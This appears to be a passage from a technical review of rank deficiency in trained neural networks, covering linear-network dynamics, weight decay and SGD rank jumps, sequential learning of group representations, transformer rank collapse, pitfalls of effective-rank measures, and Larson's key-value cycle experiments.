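The simplest example is a network that only multiplies matrices. Suppose it computes a 2 × 2 matrix as the product of two factors, the target is the identity, and the training data cover every entry. The network has already learned the first direction. In the second direction both factors have the same small weight w, so the second singular value of the product is w². The squared error in that direction is ½(1 − w²)², and gradient descent with very small steps changes w at the rate

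dw/dt = w(1 − w²).

The leading w appears because the gradient for one factor's weight contains the other factor's weight. While both are small, neither changes much, and the network stays close to rank 1. With three factors the singular value is w³, and each gradient contains the product of the two other weights:

dw/dt = w²(1 − w³).

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which subtracts 2λw from either rate. The table gives the time until the second singular value reaches 0.5.

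| Starting weight | Weight decay λ | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.0 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.7 | never |

With two factors, the rank-1 state is temporary. Any positive weight grows as long as λ is below ½, and a smaller starting weight only delays the growth. With three factors and weight decay, a weight below about 2λ shrinks to zero, so the rank-1 state has its own basin of attraction. A network that starts inside this basin never learns the second direction. This failure is easy to recognise because the squared error stays near ½.

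Small initial weights also lengthen the gaps between the times when different directions appear, especially in deeper networks. Without weight decay, lowering the starting weight from 0.05 to 0.01 delays a direction by 1.6 units of time with two factors and by 80 with three. Weaker directions also take longer to learn. In the two-factor network with a starting weight of 0.01, a direction with a target singular value of 0.1 takes 35 units to reach half that value, compared with 4.6 for a direction with a target of 1. A short run can therefore end at low rank just because the weaker directions have not yet appeared. In a rotation matrix all the singular values are 1, so any difference in timing must come from the starting weights or from how hard each direction is to compute.

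Weight decay also penalises some perfect fits more than others. With L factors, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a singular value s is L × s^(2/L). Suppose only the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix is observed, and both entries are 1. The identity (singular values 1 and 1) and the all-ones matrix (2 and 0) both fit. With two factors, the smallest sum is 4 for either matrix, but with three it is 6 for the identity and about 4.76 for the all-ones matrix. In very deep networks, every non-zero singular value adds about L to the sum, whatever its size, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the rank.

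### Jumps that go only one way

*Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) studies linear networks trained on matrix completion with weight decay. With two factors, every local minimum is global, and gradient descent reaches a global minimum with probability 1. With three or more factors, there can be local minima of several ranks, and the point where all weights are zero is always a local minimum.

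Wang and Jacot prove that gradient descent avoids minima whose rank is too low to fit the observed entries if the weight decay and learning rate are small enough. The proof assumes that training from the same starting point without weight decay would reach zero loss. With very little decay, training follows the decay-free run until its loss is at most half the lowest loss possible for a matrix whose rank is too low. The loss does not rise after that, so the network cannot fall back to such a rank.

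Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random sample of the data, so the loss can rise and this argument no longer holds. The main theorem concerns regions B₁, B₂ and so on, where B_r surrounds the solutions of rank r or less. If the learning rate is small enough, SGD eventually enters B_r from any starting point and never leaves it.

As in the three-factor example, SGD cannot leave the low-rank region because weight decay outweighs the gradient of the loss along any direction with tiny weights, whichever entry SGD draws. SGD enters the region by chance. If it draws its entries from the same r columns of a d × d matrix for T steps in a row, weight decay shrinks the remaining columns of the last factor to almost nothing. This has probability at least (r/d)^T, where T is of the order of 1/(λη) and η is the learning rate.

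The theorem also holds for r = 1. With constant weight decay and a constant learning rate, SGD therefore ends at rank 1 or below, even when fitting the data requires a higher rank, and it never recovers the lost directions. Wang and Jacot acknowledge this and suggest training long enough to remove surplus rank, but not much longer. They also concede that the expected wait may be absurdly long. For a 2 × 2 matrix with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50 and the probability is about 10⁻¹⁵. Yet when they trained a three-factor network with these values, it jumped to a lower rank after about 2,000 steps, so jumps presumably happen more easily in practice than the proof suggests.

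The lower rank was the right answer in that experiment. Wang and Jacot gave the network three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, chosen so that some value of the fourth would make the rank 1. They copied the network at various times and finished training the copies with little noise and little decay. Copies made before the jump stayed at rank 2 and got the fourth entry wrong, while copies made after it got the entry right. On a harder version, none of five three-factor networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-factor networks did.

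The theorem covers linear networks and sampling with replacement. In ordinary training, SGD goes through the whole dataset before it repeats an example, so a jump would have to happen within one pass. Wang and Jacot expect similar results for non-linear networks but do not prove any.

### Low rank as a false symmetry

A non-linear network can fit data even when its rank is too low for a linear network to fit them. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest number of intermediate values through which a network can compute it. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set, because the network can map each input to its own point on a line and then map those points to the right outputs. For example, a network could label the 60 elements of A5 with the numbers 1 to 60.

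Weight decay favors this rank-1 fit in very deep networks. For a function of bottleneck rank k, the minimum sum of squared weights is roughly kL plus a constant, where L is the number of layers. For a rank-1 fit, it is only L plus a constant, but that constant grows with the number of training examples because the line has to wind through all the outputs. Jacot proves that the best solution is close to rank 1 if the network is deep enough. He also argues that the best solution has the true rank over a range of moderate depths, and that this range widens as the training set grows.

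A year later, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) connected rank with symmetry. If some transformation of the input never changes a function's output, the function does not need to represent what the transformation changes, so it can have a lower rank. A network whose rank is too low has therefore learned symmetries that the task does not have. For example, if a transformer tracks only parity in S4, multiplying the product by any even permutation leaves its output the same.

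In an experiment on synthetic data with a true rank of 2, deeper networks ended at lower ranks, and beyond 25 layers all the weights went to zero. The solutions Jacot found with too low a rank all failed to fit the data, although his earlier paper proves that rank-deficient solutions that fit the data exist in deep enough networks. He suggests that those solutions become too irregular as the dataset grows, or that their basins are very narrow. This is evidence against expecting low-loss, rank-deficient solutions in ordinary deep networks, but it comes from one researcher's experiments on fully connected networks.

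### Learning a group one representation at a time

This theory dates from 2022 to 2024 and does not deal with group composition. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, analyse the task directly, for a network with one hidden layer that reads k elements at once and outputs a vector encoding their product. They prove that when training starts from vanishingly small weights, the network learns the group's irreducible representations one at a time. At each stage it learns the remaining representation ρ with the highest score:

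score = ‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C × n)^((k−1)/2)

Here n is the dimension of ρ, x̂(ρ) is the part of the encoding that belongs to ρ, and C is 1 for real representations and 2 for others. In one-hot encoding, which gives each element a vector with a single 1, x̂(ρ) has the same size for every ρ, so for S4 the order depends only on dimension. The table applies the formula to S4 and lists the share of the initial squared error that each representation removes once the encoding has mean zero.

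| Representation of S4 | Dimension | Score for k = 2 | Score for k = 8 | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| two-dimensional | 2 | 0.71 | 0.088 | 17% |
| each three-dimensional one | 3 | 0.58 | 0.021 | 39% |

(The theorem requires all scores to differ, so the encoding has to depart slightly from one-hot to break the tie between the two three-dimensional representations.)

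The network first learns parity, then the six cosets of V4, and only then a faithful representation. On this account, rank deficiency is an ordinary stage of training, and the bias towards low dimensions strengthens as sequences get longer. But the stages before the faithful representation have high loss. After the network has learned the sign and two-dimensional representations, 78% of the error remains. Even after it learns the first three-dimensional representation, when its outputs already distinguish all 24 elements, 39% remains because the target encoding contains both three-dimensional representations.

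A network that is too narrow can stay at one stage permanently. Marchetti and colleagues prove that, for S4, 768 hidden units are enough for pairs of elements and about 92 million are enough for sequences of eight. In their experiments with cyclic groups, networks of intermediate width often found partial solutions. Their proof also assumes that each neuron keeps the representation it first learns, which they observed but did not prove.

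This theory does not cover recurrent networks, but some of them learned S4 in the same order. LSTMs trained by Zhang and Li first reached an accuracy of 8.3–8.5%, which corresponds to classes of twelve elements, and then 24.7–25.3%, which corresponds to classes of four. Three GRU runs went from 25% to about 50%, which corresponds to classes of two. The LSTM stages were short. Zhang and Li evaluated the networks every 50 updates, and the stages lasted between 2 and 23 evaluations.

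Transformers followed the scores less closely. Zhang and Li encoded S3 × C3, the group of pairs with one element from S3 and one from the cyclic group of order 3, so that different representations had matching scores. The transformers learned the cyclic part accurately but learned only parity for the S3 part, so the score alone does not determine what a network learns.

A network can make considerable progress during the long stretches of flat loss that staged learning produces, so a flat loss is not enough to show that its internal state has stopped changing. In one experiment in *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) trained two-layer networks on a function of two directions in the input. After 200 updates the loss had barely moved, but the alignment between the network's directions and the true ones had risen from 0.03 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting only the output weights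 would have left an error of 0.83 at the start of training, but 0.46 after those 200 updates. Kumar proves similar results for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and very small initial weights, under conditions too restrictive to cover this example.

### Failed runs that needed more training

Some configurations of Larson's networks for composing key-value pairs looked untrainable until Larson trained them for longer. With eight pairs arranged in a cycle, most runs converged once Larson doubled the training to 40,000 steps. With 12 and 16 pairs, none of five runs had converged at 40,000 steps. At 80,000 steps, all three new runs converged for 12 pairs and two of three for 16. Larson therefore recommends repeating a failed configuration with 2 to 2.5 times as many steps before calling it untrainable.

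More training steps did not always help. The remaining run with 16 pairs still failed after 120,000 steps. The runs with larger states also levelled off, at mean cosines between 0.88 and 0.92 for d = 32 and at 0.39 for d = 64.

These reversals are limited evidence that training leaves a low-rank solution, because Larson shows that recovery improved with training but not that the failed runs had too little rank beforehand. The runs at d = 32 retrieved the pairs poorly even though they had nearly all the rank they needed. Some runs appeared to fail only because training was too short, but it is unknown whether those networks were ever in a rank-deficient solution.

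### Five million updates on S4

The strongest evidence of persistence is one transformer that Zhang and Li trained on S4 for five million updates. At the end of training, it tracked the exact product for the first nine positions. From position 17 onwards, it got parity right 99.67% of the time, but when parity was right, it chose the correct element only 8.28% of the time, close to the chance rate of 1 in 12. It never began to learn the next quotient, S3. Parity narrows the six S3 classes to three, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and the network's accuracy on these classes stayed below 34.1% throughout training.

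Other long runs made some progress and then lost part of it. On D4, one transformer tracked 37 positions exactly after three million updates but only 21 after five million. Its accuracy over positions 17 to 100 peaked at 62.5% and ended at 51.9%. Changing the conditions could matter more than training for longer. When the inputs came from a small set of generators instead of the whole group, five-layer networks tracked D4 exactly for 51–58 positions, compared with 3–6 for three-layer networks, although the deeper networks also had more parameters.

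To look for a cause, Zhang and Li measured whether the loss still pushed the transformers to separate the members of a class. Suppose a network for A4 identifies the right class of four and gives each member a probability of ¼. If the first member is correct, the loss pushes the four scores in the direction (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). If the second is correct, the direction is (−¼, ¾, −¼, −¼), and so on. The four directions add up to zero. If the network's internal activity is also the same for all four members, the resulting changes to its weights cancel too.

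Zhang and Li built variants of each input that covered every member of the class and isolated the part of the gradient that distinguishes the members. For one A4 network, this part was largest at position 5 and had fallen to 1.63% of that value by position 40. They then took the label gradients, the part of the gradient that comes from the correct answers, and divided the length of their sum by the sum of their lengths. This ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. At position 40, it was between 0.8% and 3.3% in nine transformers trained on A4, SL(2,3) and S4.

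Cancellation would explain why training stalls, but it could also result from the stall. Any network that treats the members of a class alike will tend to produce gradients that cancel, whatever stopped it from separating them. Zhang and Li tried to settle this by altering the gradients during training. General perturbations did not extend exact tracking beyond the control runs. A change in a direction taken from later training improved accuracy locally but did not extend exact tracking either. Zhang and Li leave the causal question open. The fact that the recurrent networks passed through the same classes without stalling suggests that something else is also involved.

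The S4 transformer did not reach low loss, because most of the loss at later positions remains when a model tracks only parity. The run shows that an incomplete state can last for a very long time under one set of training conditions, though the loss was still high enough to show that the state was incomplete.

### Rank collapse in transformers

A different problem, depth-induced rank collapse, also causes low rank. Here rank means the number of independent directions among the internal vectors for the words of a text, not the rank of a matrix that stores a group element. A transformer normally keeps these vectors apart with skip connections, which carry each word's vector forward past every layer. If the skip connections are too weak, attention repeatedly averages the vectors until they all point in nearly the same direction.

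In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) deliberately produced this collapse in small language models of 12 and 24 layers by scaling the skip connections down to 2% of their normal strength. None of the 18 collapsed networks recovered its rank during 4,000 further steps without treatment. The eight networks in the main study had losses 1.73 to 1.94 nats (units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) higher than healthy networks, and predicted text hardly better than a model that uses only word frequencies.

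The collapse persisted because almost no gradient reached the weights that determine which words the network attends to. In 17 of the 18 networks, this gradient was below 10⁻⁶ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. When all the vectors are alike, attending to a different word changes nothing, so adjusting those weights does not reduce the loss. Adding a loss term that rewarded higher rank did not help because its gradient, though about a tenth as large as that of the main loss, faded before reaching the layers where the collapse formed.

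When Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the skip connections, all 18 networks recovered their rank, but each needed connections at least 12 times as strong as at the point of collapse. In a separate test, they left the skip connections intact and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 updates. The rank fell below the threshold for collapse within ten updates, but the gradient still reached the attention weights, and all eight networks recovered their rank without intervention. With a factor of 32, none of the eight recovered within 4,000 steps, although their rank was rising. Networks that recovered their rank did not recover their performance in either experiment. Their loss remained 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of healthy networks after the skip connections were restored, and 0.86 to 1.04 nats above it after the burst of high learning rate.

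## What effective rank can and cannot show

Hofmann and Mäder's collapsed networks regained their rank but not their performance, so a normal rank does not prove that a network is sound. A low rank can also mislead, because the value depends on where a researcher measures the state, what the calculation subtracts and which formula it uses. Larson's work on groups shows this best, because he knows what rank his networks should have and describes the faults in his own procedure.

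### Larson's procedure

Larson assumes that the state Z(w) for a word w matches its target apart from an overall scale and a choice of axes:

Z(w) ≈ c × Q [ρ(w) ⊕ B] Qᵀ

Here ρ(w) is the d_min × d_min matrix of the product, and B is the 2 × 2 spare block, which holds either an identity matrix or zeros. The symbol ⊕ places the two blocks along the diagonal, c is a number, and Q is a rotation or reflection. The procedure has six steps:

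1. Collect the states for many words that the network did not see in training.
2. Subtract their average from each of them.
3. Find the d_min directions along which these centred states vary most.
4. Restrict each original state to those directions, which gives a d_min × d_min matrix.
5. Compute the effective rank of that matrix.
6. Fit one c and one Q on 30 fresh words, apply them to 20 others, and count how many of the 20 have a cosine above 0.9 with the true matrix.

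Effective rank measures how many directions the state uses, while the count on fresh words tests whether the state holds the right matrix. A faithful representation stays faithful when the axes change, so the score should not depend on the choice of axes. But the change of axes, Q, has to be the same for every word. If each word had its own Q, a quarter-turn about one axis of the cube would match a quarter-turn about any other, and the score would test only the angle of rotation.

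Larson originally fitted only the scale, because his uncapped networks had learned almost the same axes as the target. In the rank-cap experiment with zeros in the spare block, fitting only the scale gave very different scores from fitting both the scale and the axes. He attributes the difference to the target's equal singular values, which leave the axes arbitrary. He had decided beforehand to rely on the fit that included both.

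The sample of 20 words is small. If a network recovers 65% of all words, its score on 20 of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Why the states need centring

When the spare block holds an identity matrix, the search for dominant directions fails without centring. A perfect state Z is then a rotation or reflection of the whole space, so ZZᵀ is the identity for every word. All directions are equally strong, so any choice of the top d_min is arbitrary.

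Centring works because the matrices of a non-trivial irreducible representation average to zero over the group. Multiplying their average by any ρ(g) only reorders the sum, so the whole group fixes every column of the average, and the only vector it fixes is zero. Subtracting the average therefore removes the constant identity block and leaves the representation intact. Larson's artificial model, which made no errors, scored 0.9996 with centring and 0.705 without. If the spare block contains zeros instead, the average is already zero, so centring makes no difference in theory.

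Centring can also make effective rank misleading, because effective rank ignores how much variation is left after the mean is subtracted. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, trained networks to control simulated objects by predicting their own encodings of future images. Ten of these networks had no safeguard against collapse, and their encodings were almost identical for every input, with less than a millionth of the total squared length varying. The remaining variation was numerical noise, but its effective rank was 69.4, higher than the 52.7 of healthy networks. A separate audit of the same ten networks found an effective rank of about 1, presumably because the calculation treated values near the numerical limit differently.

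Reporting the share of squared length that varies between inputs guards against this error. For a perfect S4 state, that share is 60% with an identity in the spare block and 100% with zeros. If a network wrote the identity matrix for every word, the share would be zero, but Larson's restricted effective rank would still be 3, because he applies the formula to each state and not to the differences between states.

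### Too little rank and too much

The restricted matrix has only d_min rows and columns, so its effective rank can reveal too little rank but never too much.

Measuring the whole state removes this limit, and the result was still just below d_min with zeros in the spare block. This is only a partial answer, because the loss compares the whole state with the target and so penalises anything the network writes in the spare block.

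The whole-state measure does separate these networks from ones that lack a direction. For S4, a network capped at rank 2 had an effective rank of 1.95, compared with 2.95 for an uncapped one. Across the five groups, the gap ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Effective rank can therefore detect one missing direction within this range of d_min, but this may not hold for larger groups. The uncapped networks fell 5–10% short of d_min in the restricted measure, and the same percentage shortfall would equal a whole direction once d_min reaches 10 to 20.

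### Two formulas, two answers

Stable rank is much lower for the same networks. The last column of the table gives the stable rank of a state that lacks one direction and has equal singular values in the others.

| Group | d_min | Effective rank | Stable rank | Stable rank with one direction missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.45 | 1 |
| S4 | 3 | 2.85 | 2.16 | 2 |
| A5 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.08 | 2 |
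| S5 | 4 | 3.59 | 2.36 | 3 |
| A6 | 5 | 4.74 | 3.34 | 4 |

For S5 and A6, the trained networks have a lower stable rank than a state that lacks a direction. For S4 and A5, the difference is too small to be useful. Anyone who compared stable rank with d_min would conclude that all five groups had deficient solutions.

Larson attributes the gap between effective rank and stable rank to one direction being weaker than the others, which lowers stable rank more. For S4, singular values of 1, 0.97 and 0.46 would give an effective rank of 2.85 and a stable rank of 2.15, close to the measured values. A state with these singular values can still have a cosine of 0.96 with a cube rotation, so the weak direction adds only about 0.04 to the loss.

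The order of the groups is the same under both formulas, with a rank correlation of 0.975. Effective rank therefore rises with d_min under either formula, but whether it roughly equals d_min depends on which formula is used. The rank-cap experiment avoids this issue because it limits the ordinary rank.

Some methods of estimating dimension fail on finite groups. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) examined a common one that uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. On a smooth surface, the ratio of these distances varies from point to point, and the distribution of ratios gives the dimension. In an exact group representation, a rotation or reflection can carry any point to any other, so the ratio is the same everywhere and there is no distribution to fit. Adding noise to the points produces an estimate, but it depends on the amount of noise.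 For a network that had learned addition modulo 47 perfectly, the estimator gave a dimension of 68 for vectors with only 64 components.

### High rank with the wrong contents

An effective rank of 3 does not show that a network has learned the cube rotations. A network that responded to each S4 word with a random cube rotation would have an effective rank of exactly 3, but would be right on only one word in 24 on average. Combining the sign and two-dimensional representations of S4 also gives rank 3, although the combined representation cannot distinguish the elements of V4. The test on fresh words would detect this solution, because its average cosine with the cube rotations is zero in any axes. Effective rank would not detect it, and did not detect the recurrent networks that used three directions to track cosets of A5.

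A less extreme case is the key-value experiment with 32 × 32 states, where all three runs fell short of the 0.7 recovery that Larson had set as the criterion for success. Those networks had over 90% of the rank they needed, but many of their directions were slightly off. The mean cosines were so close to the threshold of 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees) that small changes in angle move many queries across it, so recovery exaggerates the differences between the three runs.

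The group networks also had nearly all the rank they needed, but recovered only about two thirds of the words. Word length may explain this. Lengths from one to eight elements are equally likely, so a network that recovered every word of up to five elements and none of the longer ones would score 62.5%, close to the uncapped networks' averages. This is only a conjecture, but it fits the high cosines of the S5 networks on words of two to five elements. Effective rank could not confirm or rule out a failure on longer words, because the wrong rotation has the same rank as the right one.

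The effective rank of one part of a network is also a poor predictor of the rank of later parts. In one run, Sun and colleagues added a penalty that raised the effective rank of a network's encodings to 27.9, higher than the 21.1 of a healthy network. The predictions computed from those encodings had an effective rank of only 3.0, compared with 49.1 in the healthy network.

### Directions the task does not use

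Four of Larson's networks with 16 × 16 states learned the cycle of eight pairs almost perfectly, even when he applied the state repeatedly. Their whole-state effective rank was 16.0, although storing eight pairs takes only eight directions.

To examine the rest of the state, Larson split each state into blocks. The block that acts on the eight-dimensional space of the stored vectors had an effective rank between 7.999 and 8.000, and it differed from an ideal cycle by 0.7–2.4%. The block that acts on the other eight dimensions also had an effective rank of about 8, but it hardly affected the answers, because every query starts in the space of the stored vectors and the part of the state that leads out of that space made up less than 1.5% of the state's size. The loss therefore barely constrains the second block.

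Networks do not always fill the directions that the loss leaves free. In the ordinary key-value task, the whole-state effective rank for eight pairs stayed close to 8, although the loss left just as much of the state unconstrained. A whole-state effective rank of 16 could therefore mean that the network stores 16 pairs, or that it stores eight and has filled the remaining directions with something irrelevant. Larson could distinguish the two cases because he knew the stored vectors.

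Networks that learn their own encoding can also use far more directions than d_min. Addition modulo 47 needs only two, but the group has 23 two-dimensional representations, and an exact solution that uses all of them spans 46 dimensions. Kam and colleagues estimated how many representations the weights contained in one-hidden-layer networks trained on cyclic groups of different sizes. Among networks with about 20, losses differed by a factor of up to 2,500. The number of representations explained 59% of the variance in loss, while the width of the hidden layer explained 92%. A model that assigns representations to neurons at random explained 91% of the variance in the number of representations, so a high count in these networks mainly reflects the number of neurons.

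### What the starting weights leave behind

A network's singular values can also depend on how its training began. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that solve problems such as Sudoku by applying the same update many times. The weights of networks that started from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors, ended with a stable rank of 70–89, compared with 20–30 for networks that started from other matrices. Both versions solved 34% of the harder Sudoku puzzles. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that such differences can reflect a network's history and not only its performance.

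This result concerns the weights, not the states, and the version without orthogonal matrices had only three runs. However, the starting weights can also affect the rank of the states. Before training, the encodings of one network in *SADL* had an effective rank of 33.2, even though only 0.01% of their squared length varied between inputs. After one epoch with an ordinary safeguard against collapse, the encodings were more distinct, with 3.9% of their squared length varying between inputs, but their effective rank had fallen to 17.3.

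Rank can still carry some information about competence. Viakhirev and colleagues found that the stable rank of the hidden states midway through training predicted which networks would later solve harder problems. When they compared a network that succeeded with one that failed, the successful one had the higher rank 77% of the time. But differences in the networks' design partly explain this result, and training accuracy alone separated successes from failures 85% of the time.

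### Comparing a network with its twin

One way to account for a network's history is to compare the network with another that has the same history. Sun and colleagues did this for ten random seeds. For each seed, they trained a reference network and a candidate that used a different software routine to compute attention. They compared the two after the same amount of training and on the same inputs. To account for the choice of inputs, they resampled the input sequences 10,000 times, and they recorded a drop only if the candidate's effective rank was reliably below that of the reference network.

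A drop appeared in all ten candidates without a safeguard against collapse, five of the ten with an ordinary safeguard, and none of the ten with Sun and colleagues' method.

A paired comparison can detect a change in effective rank relative to the reference, but it can't show whether the reference itself has enough rank. The references here were poor. They reached 3% of the highest possible effective rank and succeeded at 32% of the control tasks, compared with 37% and 65% for networks trained with the new method. The candidates with an ordinary safeguard also succeeded at 32% of the tasks, although half of them had shown a drop in effective rank. In group tasks, d_min can be used to judge whether the reference has enough rank.

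Pairing networks by seed matters because recovery depends on the seed, ranging from 0.50 to 0.85 among Larson's uncapped A6 networks. All 16 of Larson's networks capped at d_min, for S4, A5, S5 and A6, reached at least 90% of the recovery of the uncapped network with the same seed.

### Capping during training and truncating afterwards

A researcher can test whether a network needs the directions it uses by capping the rank throughout training, or by training the network freely and then truncating its state to the k strongest directions. The first method tests whether a network can learn the task with fewer directions, while the second tests whether the trained network relies on the weaker ones.

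A network trained with its rank capped at k can adapt to the limit. If the network succeeds, k directions are enough for that target and score. If it fails, there may be no solution of rank k, or training may have missed one. Enforcing the cap can also cause failures, as it did in two of Larson's cycle runs, which became numerically unstable. His main key-value sweep kept only one recovery figure per setting, so distinguishing such failures from a real lack of capacity requires other evidence, such as the cosine ceiling proof.

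Truncation shows whether a particular network depends on the directions removed. If accuracy falls, the network was using them, but another network might not need them. For example, the cycle networks have 16 nearly equal singular values, so the eight strongest directions would be an almost arbitrary half of the state. Truncating to rank 8 would probably ruin their accuracy, even though a rank-8 state can store the cycle perfectly. If accuracy doesn't change, as on the ProsQA puzzles, the removed directions may be unnecessary, or the network may not read the state at all.

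A cap can also change how easily a network learns. In Larson's first S4 run, the network capped at rank 3 recovered 80% of the words, while the uncapped one recovered 65%. He suggests this is because the capped network did not have to learn to keep the spare directions empty. Over four runs, the capped network did better twice and tied twice, so he treats this explanation as unconfirmed.

### Low rank in pretrained models

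In language models that use linear attention, each layer keeps a matrix state. In the simplest version, the layer adds the product of a value and a key to this state for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. Two 2026 papers measured the rank of these states in pretrained models: *The Key to State Reduction in Linear Attention*, by Nazari and Rusch, and *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, by another team. According to Larson, both treat low rank as a sign that the model leaves capacity unused. He offers the alternative explanation that the state has the rank its task requires.

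Measuring a model's rank cannot show whether the model is wasting useful capacity or the task requires no more. In either case, the model might keep its performance after a researcher removed the weakest directions. If training raised the rank, the model should improve only if it had been wasting useful capacity. Yoon's small text models weakly support the wasted-capacity explanation, because those with higher-rank weights tended to have lower loss. However, this is only a correlation, and a better-trained model could have higher rank for other reasons.

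Low rank figures can also result from how rank is measured. After t tokens the state's rank is at most t, so short texts give low ranks whatever the task. Nazari and Rusch use stable rank, which gave only 59–73% of d_min for Larson's group networks even though those networks used almost all the directions they needed. Larson's explanation is also incomplete, because nobody knows what rank ordinary text requires. His group experiments show that trained rank can follow the required rank when the experimenter sets it, but this is weak evidence about models trained on text.

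### An order of checks

These experiments suggest the following order for diagnosing a rank-deficient solution, starting with the checks that take the least work. No known study has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Establish the required rank.** With a prescribed target, this is the target's rank. With a free encoding, d_min applies only if the network updates its state by matrix multiplication and its readout meets the conditions of Sarkar and colleagues' theorem. If the required rank is unknown, effective rank can describe the state but cannot show a deficit.
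2. **Replace the state with noise.** If performance does not change, the network is not using the state and its rank is irrelevant.
3. **Score fresh inputs.** For a target with d equal singular values, any state whose cosine exceeds √((d − 1)/d) must have rank d or more. For S4, with zeros in the spare block, a cosine above 0.816 rules out a missing direction without any measurement of rank. A lower cosine may come from missing rank or from directions that point the wrong way.
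4. **Examine the singular values.** Check first how much of the state varies between inputs. Then list the singular values for the whole state and for the part the task uses, since a single figure can hide a weak direction or count an irrelevant one.
5. **Compare with other networks.** Useful references are a successful network with the same seed and training time, and one capped at a rank just below the requirement. If the suspect network resembles the capped one, train it for longer, because the missing direction may simply not have appeared yet.
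6. **Cap the rank during training.** Train new networks with caps at the suspected rank and one above it. If the lower cap does as well as the higher one, the suspect network's rank was sufficient and its errors have another cause. If only the higher cap succeeds in several runs, missing rank is the likely cause, and a proved ceiling can confirm it.

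## Whether equal training loss means equal generalisation

Training loss measures a network's errors only on the training cases. Two networks that give the same outputs on those cases have equal loss, however they behave elsewhere. Networks with equal loss can also differ on the training cases themselves, because the loss is an average. One network may make large errors on a few inputs while another makes small errors on many. Equal loss guarantees equal behaviour only under strong conditions, such as when both networks have zero loss, only one output for each input gives zero loss, and the training data cover every case of interest.

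Networks with equal training loss can therefore generalise differently, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do. Most studies compare networks whose losses are similar rather than equal, and few vary the rank.

### A cycle with one direction missing

The clearest case involving rank is the cycle task in Larson's key-value experiments. The network writes a 16 × 16 matrix Z that should turn each of eight perpendicular vectors e₁, …, e₈ into the next one, and e₈ back into e₁. To move h steps along the cycle, Larson applies Z h times, with nothing learned in between. He trained the networks on one to three applications and tested them on up to 21.

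Four of the five networks without a rank cap recovered at least 99.96% of the queries at every depth. A network with its rank capped at 7, one below the rank required for exact storage, recovered 99.6% after one application, 88.1% after seven and 6.0% after 21.

This is the only one of the three capped runs that converged. Its loss was also close to that of the uncapped networks, but not equal. The capped network's mean cosine was about 0.93 at the depths it trained on, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.07. The four successful uncapped networks were within 2.4% of the ideal cycle, so their loss was probably well under 0.01. The recovery score is too tolerant to show this difference.

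Depth 21 also has the same correct answers as depth 5, because eight steps lead back to the start. The capped network recovered 94.7% of those answers after five applications and 6.0% after 21. The drop therefore measures how errors build up, not whether the network can reach an unfamiliar target.

Errors can also build up in networks without a rank cap, so a decline under repeated application does not show that a network is rank-deficient. The fifth uncapped network recovered 93% of the queries after one application, 16% after seven and 0.01% after 21, a faster decline than the capped network's.

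### Why the loss can compound

Let C be the ideal cycle and u the direction, of length 1, that a rank-7 matrix lacks. The closest such matrix to C is

Z = C(I − uuᵀ).

The first application removes the part of the input along u and then moves the rest one step along the cycle. The second application again removes whatever now lies along u. In terms of the original input, that part lay along C⁻¹u. After h applications the matrix has removed, one after another, the parts along

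u, C⁻¹u, C⁻²u, …, C^(−(h−1))u.

If the cycle maps u to itself or to −u, these are all the same direction, and nothing more is lost after the first application. The eight-step cycle has two such directions: the sum e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈ and the alternating sum e₁ − e₂ + … − e₈. A rank-7 matrix that lacks one of them has a cosine of √(7/8), or 0.935, for every query at every depth, so it would recover 100% of the queries after 21 applications or any greater number.

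Now suppose the missing direction is instead e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − e₅ − e₆ − e₇ − e₈, scaled to length 1. This matrix also has rank 7, with seven singular values of 1, and its cosine after one application is also 0.935 for every query. But the cycle shifts this pattern of signs into a different one, so the second application removes another component. The cosine falls to 0.885 for six of the queries and 0.892 for the other two, and recovery drops from 100% to zero. With further applications the cosine approaches 0.707. If training scored only single applications, neither the loss nor the rank would distinguish this matrix from the previous one, which generalises to any depth.

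Larson's training included two and three applications, which penalises such a direction but adds little loss for a small departure from a harmless one. If u lies 15 degrees away from the sum of all eight vectors, towards the alternating sum, the average loss over one to three applications is 0.071, compared with 0.065 when u is exactly the sum. The table compares the two calculated cases with Larson's capped network.

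| Applications | Cosine, u mapped to itself | Mean cosine, u 15° away | Mean cosine, Larson's network | Recovery at 0.9, Larson's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.947 |
| 7 | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.881 |
| 21 | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.060 |

After 21 applications, the matrix with the 15-degree departure recovers no queries, and the matrix without it recovers all of them. Their training losses differ by less than 0.01. The 15-degree case is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Larson's matrix, which had lost more by depth 21.

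Larson tested the explanation by calculating the expected cosines from the part of Z that acts on the eight stored vectors. His predictions were within 0.008 of the measured values for up to seven applications. At 21 applications he predicted 0.754, which was lower than the measured value. The calculation therefore accounts well for the early decline but only roughly for the later one.

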